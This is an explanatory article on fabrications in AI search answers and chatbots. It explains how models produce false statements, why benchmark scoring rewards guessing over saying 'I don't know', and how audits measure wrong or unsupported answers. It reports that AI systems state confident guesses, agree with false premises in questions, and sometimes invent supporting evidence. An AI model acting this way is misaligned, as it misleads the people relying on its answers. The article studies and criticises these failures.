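# Unnoticed fabrications in AI search and reference answers

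## What changes when a search engine writes the answer itself?

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search or reference question, with or without links to sources. Google puts one, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT reply almost entirely with AI answers. Most statements in these answers are true, but some are false and read exactly like the true ones around them, so readers see no reason to check them, even when checking would take only a minute or two.

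A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, without looking up any facts. After "The capital of Australia is", the token for Canberra gets a high probability and the one for Sydney a lower one because of the words that appeared around each name in the training text.

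A search engine that writes its own answers still gets many facts right. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked several systems 249 questions about capital cities. One of them, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could choose whether to search the web, answered every question correctly without searching. The same system did badly on recent events. In September 2025, when the death of the boxer Ricky Hatton was in the news, it answered a query about the cause of his death by saying he was alive.

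The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes from documents found first. The software turns the question into one or more searches, collects passages from the resulting pages, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then continues that longer text in the ordinary way, and the software attaches links. According to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search, breaks one question into many related searches and writes a single response from the results.

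Retrieval gives the model fresher and more specific material, but the model still writes the answer rather than copying it, and the links beside it are weaker support than they seem. *Google Search*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, compares these links with a scholar's citations. A scholar who cites a document claims that it supports the sentence, whereas a link in an AI answer means only that the system consulted the document and that the information might be in it.

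### What the ranked list left to the reader

A conventional results page holds about ten links, each with a short extract in the publisher's own words. Readers see the source before deciding whether to believe it, and a health service, a shop and a forum look different even in the list. Kirsten and colleagues cite older studies in which users rarely looked beyond the first ten results and often not beyond the first three. But users still chose among the results, and there were often signs that they had chosen badly. Common Sense Media mentions some of these signs, including a strange web address, the design of the page and an obvious mismatch with the query.

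When a search engine writes the answer itself, the software chooses the sources and merges them into one text. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI systems. On average, 53% of the websites behind an AI Overview were missing from the ordinary top ten for the same query, and 27% were missing even from the top hundred. So the answer often relies on pages the reader would never have seen. That could be a gain, since someone who stops at the third result would miss a good page at rank 60. It also means that readers have little basis for judging the sources as they usually would. Common Sense Media's researchers audited more than 2,100 links from Google's AI answers and traced 29% to Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites where nobody edits what users post. About 30% led to government agencies, universities or peer-reviewed research, and Google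 displayed all the links in the same format.

AI answers also change from one run to the next. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, only 18% of the source pages for AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Answers to questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" changed within five minutes in up to 27% of cases. Someone who repeats a colleague's search may therefore get a different answer, and a false statement can disappear before anyone else notices it.

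### How AI answers reached most people who search

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had no access to the web and gave no sources, but people soon used it instead of a search engine to look things up. In February 2023 Microsoft connected an OpenAI model to its Bing search index and marketed the result, Bing Chat, as a new way to search, with numbered links under the replies. People had to choose to use these products, but in May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to American users above the ordinary results, whether or not they had asked for one.

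AI Mode followed in the United States in May 2025 and spread worldwide that October. A year after the American launch, Google added a box beneath every AI Overview that opens an AI Mode conversation. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that July, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described the two as "one seamless Search experience". The ordinary links remain, and users can choose to see only links, but they now have to look for that setting.

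The companies report very large reach for these features. Deccan Chronicle's *Google's AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users* records growth from 1.5 billion monthly users in May 2025 to 2 billion, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives Google's later figure of over 2.5 billion. Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, reports that AI Mode had passed a billion by its first anniversary. These figures measure how many people a feature reached, but not how many of them read what it wrote.

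Chatbots have also become a kind of search engine. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reported that an OpenAI product lead put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion in November 2026 and its "search-like queries" at about a fifth of Google's volume. However, Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, notes that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web and that outside traffic data differ. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* adds that the company did not explain how it made the comparison. It also lists people, products and finance among the things users increasingly look up on ChatGPT.

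In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of American adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that some of that rise may come from more people recognising the summaries as AI-generated. Another 9% were not sure how often they saw them, so a fair number of people may be reading AI answers without knowing it.

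Children see AI search summaries about as often. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 75% had used them, more than had used chatbots (67%). Only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and about half had heard from a school or teacher how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. The chatbot figures are somewhat uncertain. The March survey put use among 9- to 12-year-olds at 58%, while the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, based on a separate survey, put it at just under half. It may matter more that parents and schools cannot switch off the search summaries without blocking Google Search altogether.

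### Four answers to one question

People use "hallucination" for several different faults, which need different checks. Suppose Helen Marsh, an invented cardiologist, took her medical degree at Leeds. The university has a record of it, and so does the medical licensing body in its official register. An official register is a list that a licensing body, university or employer keeps and can use to confirm a credential first-hand. A patient types, "Where did Dr Helen Marsh go to medical school?"

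The search engine might answer "Edinburgh" even though no page connects Marsh with Edinburgh. In that case, the model has filled in the name of a well-known medical school where the sentence called for one. This is a *fabrication*, a specific false statement that the system produced itself and that no source supports.

Or the answer might be Bristol, because the system retrieved a conference programme that misprinted Marsh's biography. The answer is then a *repeated falsehood*, since the model has accurately summarised a source that is wrong.

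A third possibility is Otago, where a New Zealand dermatologist also called Helen Marsh did study. The AI answer gives the cardiologist's hospital in one sentence and the dermatologist's degree in the next. *Conflation* joins true facts about two people or organisations into one false account. It also happens with places. The only mistake any system made in the test on capital cities came from Google's AI Overview, which gave Atlanta, the capital of the US state of Georgia, as the capital of the country of Georgia.

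Finally, the answer might be Leeds, with a link to a hospital page that lists Marsh's clinic hours and telephone number but no degree. The claim is true but *unsupported*, because a claim counts as supported only when the page cited for it confirms it.

If the patient follows the link in the Edinburgh case, the page will not mention Edinburgh, and a careful reader will grow suspicious. With Bristol, the link leads to the faulty programme, which repeats the error and so seems to confirm it. With Otago, it leads to a real page about a real Dr Helen Marsh, and the patient has to notice that this one treats skin. With Leeds, the patient finds nothing and may reject a correct answer. A link lets the reader check whether a source supports a claim, but only the official register shows whether the claim is true in all four cases.

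The patient also cannot tell from the answer alone which fault is present. Common Sense Media observes that these systems mix retrieved text with what the model learned in training, and that the reader cannot see which is which. An apparent fabrication may have a source that nobody has found yet.

### From a false statement to harm

A false statement in an AI answer does harm when someone reads it, fails to notice that it is false, and acts on it, whether by choosing a doctor, turning down a job applicant or repeating the claim to someone else. It can also harm people other than the reader. If a patient avoids a doctor because of an invented disciplinary record, the doctor loses too.

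Since all four things must happen, their probabilities multiply, each one taken given that the earlier ones have occurred:

P(harm) = P(false) × P(read) × P(not noticed) × P(acted on)

An error rate alone cannot tell us how much harm to expect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10% of a million answers contain a false statement of some importance. Readers reach that statement half the time, miss the error in 40% of those cases, and act on a quarter of the errors they miss, which leaves 5,000 harmful answers. Now suppose that engineers halve the error rate to 5%, but readers find the answers more dependable and relax until they miss 80% of the errors they read. There are still 5,000 harmful answers. Whether readers do relax in this way is an empirical question. Remedies can reduce either the number of false statements or the share that readers miss. Better retrieval, and systems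 that decline to answer when they lack good sources, reduce the number of false statements, while links and warnings can only work by helping readers notice the errors.

The best-known error in AI Overviews was easy to notice. In May 2024, within days of the American launch, it told a user who was searching for a way to keep cheese from sliding off pizza to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit some eleven years earlier, so it was a repeated falsehood rather than a fabrication. Huge numbers of people read it, mostly in screenshots shared for laughs, but it did almost no harm because they already knew not to eat glue.

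Readers catch errors by comparing a statement with what they already know, but people mostly look things up because they don't know them. The assessment of Google Search describes several errors that most readers would struggle to catch this way. When a tester asked what the Supreme Court had decided "last Thursday" about the privacy of students' data, AI Overview reported a unanimous decision, with a defendant and a summary of the holdings, but there had been no ruling. Asked about the outcome of a federal investigation of TikTok that was still open, it reported a $400 million settlement. During a live outbreak, both of Google's AI features named the right disease but gave the wrong numbers of cases. Asked who led Billboard's ranking of artists, AI Overview took the answer from a different chart. It added that this was Taylor Swift's first week at the top of the artist ranking, an error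 that a fan would notice but someone who needed to look up the answer might not. Swift holds the record for most weeks at the top of that ranking.

Common Sense Media calls this pattern "plausible contamination" and considers it more dangerous than outright invention because it is harder to detect. That judgement is reasonable, but the researchers tested only the software and did not measure how many readers noticed the errors. In Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, a Google spokesperson calls the queries contrived and says the company could not reproduce the findings. Axios also notes that Common Sense Media takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though the nonprofit says its funders have no part in its testing. Some of the questions rested on false premises meant to induce fabrication, so the examples are better evidence of what a plausible error looks like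 than of how often one occurs in ordinary use.

There are two further reasons to expect plausible errors to get through. First, language models tend to produce likely continuations, so their errors are often likely-sounding names, dates or sums, such as a real medical school or a settlement of about the right size. Second, people report absurd errors and engineers fix them, as Google did after the glue episode by cutting back its use of forum posts and jokes. Readers don't report a wrong graduation year that they believed. The errors the public has heard of are therefore a poor sample of those in circulation, weighted heavily towards ones that readers could catch. Many plausible errors are also small, and a date that is off by a year will seldom hurt anybody. But a wrong answer about a medical licence or a degree can look as ordinary as the right one, and a patient who relies on it cannot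 tell the difference.

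## Why do systems that search the web still state falsehoods?

Even when a system searches the web, its answers mix text from the retrieved pages with patterns the model learned in training. The errors that models make without search therefore also appear in answers with links.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral thesis. None of the three searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and said he wrote it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three invented titles would suit a machine-learning researcher of that period, and ChatGPT had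 the right university.

### Why rare facts go wrong

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, and capital cities well because they appear often in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and the text may mention most people's only once or not at all.

The share of facts that appear only once in a model's training text gives an estimate of how much is missing from it. Suppose a birdwatcher in a new country logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen just once. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next bird is a new species at about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A well-trained model assigns roughly the right total probability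 to these unseen birthdays. But it has no information about which date goes with which person, so nearly all of that probability falls on wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging one. Take a collection of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. Use the model to sort them, calling a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Then:

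error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the share of the training text those statements make up. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary pretraining also pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

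Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier form of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained very simple models on 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, false statements rose from almost none of the output to about half. The rate of false statements rose only half as much as the share, but the models also became less well calibrated as the share rose, and in the formula miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of false statements.

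The floor applies to pretrained models, and it doesn't make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate anything if it answered from a fixed table and otherwise replied "I don't know". The floor also doesn't explain every fabrication. In a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they note that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these are usually mentioned in many places. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. That may be the better explanation for the thesis too, since a researcher's thesis title tends to appear on a CV, a university page and a library catalogue.

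### What models learn about individual people

Researchers often use made-up biographies to study how language models learn facts, because a model can only have learned about a made-up person from the text they gave it. For *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues invented people, each with a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They trained a small model on biographies of these people and tested it on new wordings, so that it could not succeed by repeating sentences from its training.

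The model learned in three phases. It first picked up the overall statistics, such as which universities were common. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people. Finally, it began to connect particular people with particular universities.

In this third phase, the model began to generate false facts about people who were absent from its training text. Before then, when a biography named such a person, the model had given each university a probability in line with how common it was. Once it had learned to attach a university to a name, it did the same for unfamiliar names and put high probability on wrong answers. Its confidence was still lower on average for these people than for those in its training text, so some signal in the model could separate the two groups, but the sentence a reader sees would look the same for both.

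When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the model on biographies of new people, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the original group and was slow to learn about the new one. Mixing old biographies in with the new ones only partly helped. This is one reason to give a model new facts through search rather than further training.

Repeating training examples reduces false statements in some models but not others. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small language models on biographies they had created and found that repeating 5% of them ten times, late in training, cut false statements by roughly 40% in one model. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

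Training text can also contradict itself. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on pairs of biographies that were identical except for one fact, such as the person's university. The largest GPT-2 model calculates its prediction in 48 successive layers. The prediction grew steadily more certain until about layer 40, as it did in a model trained without contradictions, but became less certain in the last few layers as the second university gained probability. A model can therefore learn a misprint alongside the correct fact, and a small change in the question may determine which one it gives.

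All these models are much smaller than commercial ones, and real people's lives vary more than a template with six blanks allows. The experiments are good evidence about how fabrication begins, but we can't use them to estimate how often a current chatbot fabricates.

### Why models guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant. This removes many errors, and it is the natural stage to teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. But when Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

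Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the example of someone's birthday, where a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

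The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

One remedy is to take points away for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and scoring it as follows: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

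p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t, so answering is better only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The penalty is misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint but is correct in the *Nature* version.) A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence it should abstain, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Ordinary tests set t at zero, which removes the penalty and makes any guess worthwhile.

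In an experiment in the *Nature* version, four leading models of late 2025 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. An ordinary leaderboard would show a drop in accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for each error, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

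The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the question, and the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The experiment shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but it is harder to know how much of the guessing in commercial products comes from developers trying to raise these scores.

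Search reduces the need to guess, but it doesn't remove the incentive. If a search turns up nothing conclusive, a system graded only on accuracy still scores better by guessing than by not answering.

### One question, step by step

When a user asks where Dr Helen Marsh, the invented cardiologist who studied at Leeds, went to medical school, the software may first have to decide whether to search at all. The version of GPT-4o that described Ricky Hatton as alive could search, but was not required to. An answer from memory alone is at risk of every error described so far.

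In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) used a simple search system. They split Wikipedia into 100-word passages, and for each question their software picked the five that matched it best. A language model then wrote a biography from those passages, with citations. Commercial systems search far more text and may run many searches for one question, but they also have to select some text and leave out the rest.

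The search may not retrieve the right page. Marsh's degree might appear only in the official register, and many registers sit behind a search form that web crawlers don't fill in. The system then retrieves five passages that mention Marsh's clinic, her research and a charity run, but not her medical school. The model can report that it found no answer, or it can fill in a plausible school, such as Edinburgh, from memory. In the second case, the fabricated school appears among links to real pages about the right doctor.

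#### Two people with one name

The search may also return pages about someone else. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) tested retrieval software on people and things that share a name, using questions with enough detail to tell them apart. Every system was about twice as likely to fetch the wrong documents when the question was about a less popular bearer of the name than when it was about the most popular one. If the New Zealand dermatologist called Helen Marsh is better known than the cardiologist of the same name, the cardiologist's patients are more likely to get the wrong pages.

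The model then has to write one answer from passages about two people, and conflation happens at this step. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia that each belonged to several people, 4.6 on average, and asked five language models for biographies. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a different Dick Hanley, from American football. Another biography gave John Hemming, a historian and explorer of the Amazon, a physics degree from Oxford that a different John Hemming had earned. The models mixed up the namesakes even though the passages' titles often distinguished them, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

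Checking facts one at a time does not catch a biography that merges people who share a name. FActScore, a common measure, splits a text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own, and calculates the percentage that a source supports. The Hemming biography scored 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it for one John Hemming or another. Chiang and Lee's stricter version groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks them all against a single person's page. The same biography scored 71% on that version. Human annotators who applied both measures to two open models, Llama and Tulu, found that the stricter scores were 8% to 16% lower.

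A careful answer would name both doctors and say where each one went. *AmbigDocs* (2024), a test built from Wikipedia's lists of shared names, describes merging several people without naming them as the most problematic kind of answer. It also says that when a name nearly always refers to one person, an answer about that person may be more useful than no answer. That approach is sensible for most users, but systems that follow it will regularly give the famous person's biography when asked about a lesser-known person with the same name.

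#### False pages and lost qualifications

The system can also find a page about the right Helen Marsh that contains an error, which is how the misprinted conference programme turns into a statement that she studied at Bristol. Chiang and Lee told their models to use only the retrieved passages, a common instruction that discourages fabrication. But a model that follows this instruction will repeat any errors in the passages. With a looser instruction, the model could correct a page's errors from memory, but it could also replace accurate information with fabrications. Comparing several pages helps if they are independent. If three directories have copied the programme, the system will find four pages with the same error.

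Even a correct page can produce a false answer. Marsh's hospital profile might read: "She began her medical studies at Sheffield before transferring to Leeds, where she qualified." If the software cuts the text after "Sheffield", the model receives a passage that names only the wrong university. Or the model may receive the whole sentence and shorten it to "Marsh studied medicine at Sheffield", which is literally true but misleads a patient who wants to know where she qualified. Short answers are especially prone to this because words like "began", "briefly" and "was accepted by" are easy to drop. Someone who clicks the link will find Sheffield on the page and may not read further.

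The links can also be wrong independently of the text. In Chiang and Lee's set-up, the model writes citations as part of its text, so it predicts a source's number the same way it predicts a word. Other systems write the answer first, then use software to find pages that match each sentence. Both methods tend to cite a page on the right subject, such as the one with Marsh's clinic hours, but neither guarantees that the page contains the claim.

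### Questions that assume the answer

The patient's question may itself contain a mistake. Suppose the patient has heard, wrongly, that Marsh went to Edinburgh and asks instead, "When did Dr Helen Marsh graduate from Edinburgh?" Any year the system gives will confirm the mistake. "Edinburgh" also becomes a search term, which brings up pages about Edinburgh graduates. And in the text that models learn from, a question that begins with "when" usually gets a date.

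In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured how often models go along with a false assumption. They turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests. The first asked neutrally whether the claim was true, the second expressed a tentative belief in it, and the third took it for granted. The last two asked for a written piece supporting the claim, and the strongest also demanded evidence and citations. The researchers focused particularly on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

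Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. With reasoning switched on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the requests were most insistent. Reasoning also made the models less likely to give a neutral reply, so their wrong answers tended to be firmer.

The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. The models presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it in 43% of these responses, and made evidence up in about 12%. Nearly all the made-up evidence came in reply to requests for a written piece. Such requests are less like an ordinary search than the milder ones, so the highest failure rates probably overstate the risk for someone looking up a doctor. Newer models may also do better than those in the study, which were available in December 2025.

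A system could check a question's assumptions before answering, but *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak checking makes answers to general questions worse. This could happen if, for example, 5 questions in 100 contain a false assumption, and a checker catches 4 of them but also wrongly disputes a tenth of the other 95. The checker would then prevent four bad answers but spoil nine or ten good ones.

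### What better models can and cannot fix

Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Some of the gains are on errors that a web search was unlikely to fix. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", one DeepSeek model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It processes text in tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

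Better models also seem less prone to conflation. In Chiang and Lee's tests, the version of ChatGPT available in 2023 kept namesakes apart much better than the four open models did, although it received the same kind of passages. Models could improve further, because the pages often contain details that distinguish namesakes, such as a specialty, a city or a date of birth. Dropped qualifications and badly matched links could also become less common, because in those cases too the system already has the information but handles it poorly.

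A better model helps less when the information is missing or wrong at the source. If the only public page about Marsh's education is the misprinted programme, a better model will still repeat the misprint, though more fluently. It might notice that the page is a poor source for a medical degree, but it could not work out that the answer is Leeds. If no public page names her medical school, more searching will not find it. Kalai and colleagues use unlisted birthdays to make the same point, that some questions will stay unanswerable however good search becomes.

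In those cases the best a system can do is abstain or send the patient to the official register. How sure it should be before it answers depends on how the patient will use the answer. Someone settling a bet might accept a threshold of 50%, while someone choosing a surgeon might want well over 90%. People rarely say how they will use the answer, so the system has to apply a threshold they never see.

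## How often are AI search answers wrong or unsupported by their sources?

Outside researchers have measured how often AI answers are wrong and how often the pages they link to fail to support them. In audits that covered both, unsupported answers were more common than wrong ones. The rates range from a few per cent to more than half, largely because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

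### How often the answer is wrong

In April 2026 The New York Times published an audit it had commissioned from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi used software to enter SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. GPT-5 then compared each overview with the known answer. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, 85% of the overviews were correct in October and 91% in February. Search helps, since Gemini 3 gets about 28% wrong without it.

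Some of the remaining errors began with poor sources. AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, a Facebook page had no date, a travel blog was vague, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. In another case, AI Overview contradicted a good source. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him.

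This test counts an overview as correct if it gets the requested fact right, even if it gets other facts wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an answer that gave the baseball pitcher Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of his death wrong. The share of overviews containing a false statement was therefore probably higher than 9%.

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a corrected version it built from about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. That supports the study's overall finding, but a three-point difference is a third of a 9% error rate.

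The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative is harder to answer. SimpleQA is meant to be difficult, and AI Overview made only one mistake in the test on capital cities. But a search for where a particular doctor went to medical school is more like a SimpleQA question than a question about capital cities, because few pages contain the answer.

Journalists have found higher error rates in answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant inaccuracies in 20%. In all, 45% had at least one significant fault, such as inaccuracy, poor sourcing, missing context or opinion presented as fact.

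The share of answers with a significant fault varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 9% when the question was how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% when it was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing.

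Two audits from 2026 reached very different results. For Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error (Bloomberg, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). The rate for Grok, the worst of the four, was nearly 52% (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). But in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports, and many of the chatbots scored above 90%.

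Much of the gap comes from the difference in format. Suzgun and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, so a chatbot had to pick one right fact from a short list. In the NewsBench figure, a single wrong fact in a long answer counted against it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* explains that the high averages also hid lower accuracy in Hindi and a sharp drop whenever a question's premise was slightly off. The six chatbots included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their developers have since released newer models, which may well do better.

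Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT's and Google's answers to American voters' questions were becoming more accurate but were still incomplete and inconsistent.

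Earlier tests had worse results, though on demanding tasks. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. ChatGPT Search got 28% of the 200 queries completely right and 57% completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%. A year earlier, Stanford researchers tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search collections of real cases and statutes. About 17% to 33% of the answers were wrong or cited a source that did not support them.

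The measured error rate also depends on what a grader checks for, because a general check can miss specific errors that a physician would expect. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. On a general check for factual errors, 93% of the overviews passed. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had also named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these, 22% contained such a claim. Among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% did.

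### How often the sources fail to support the answer

In the same audit, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but support got worse. Among overviews whose main answer was correct, the share with at least one claim that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported, which is Oumi's standard for calling an overview trustworthy.

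The largest audit of individual claims found a much smaller share unsupported. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into individual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims, disagreed with one another about 1.4%, and did not mention 7.0%.

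An overview about the Artemis II mission, for example, stated that the spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the plan was to loop around the Moon without entering orbit. An overview about the Coachella festival stated that tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site. That may well be true, but none of the overview's sources mentioned AXS.

Some of the 11% may be due to how the claims were checked. The researchers could not read social media pages, and over half of the claims counted as contradicted by or missing from the sources came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the software read them. But the software missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews that people checked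 by hand, so some unsupported claims may not have been counted.

According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google replied that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and may run related searches that go beyond the user's question. That could explain where some unsupported claims come from, but it doesn't help readers, who can check only the pages they can see.

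Sources supported a much smaller share of statements in the health audit. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, Oumi's publicly available checking model, to compare each cited statement with the pages attached to it. The model classified 47% of the statements as supported. After correcting for the model's errors, the researchers estimated the true share at 57% (95% confidence interval, 45% to 69%). In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

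These percentages leave out factual statements to which Google had attached no link, which made up a fifth of everything in the overviews. Counting them as unsupported would lower the supported share to about 40%. Nearly 18% of overviews had no links on high-risk questions, where a reader might most want them, compared with 6% on low-risk questions.

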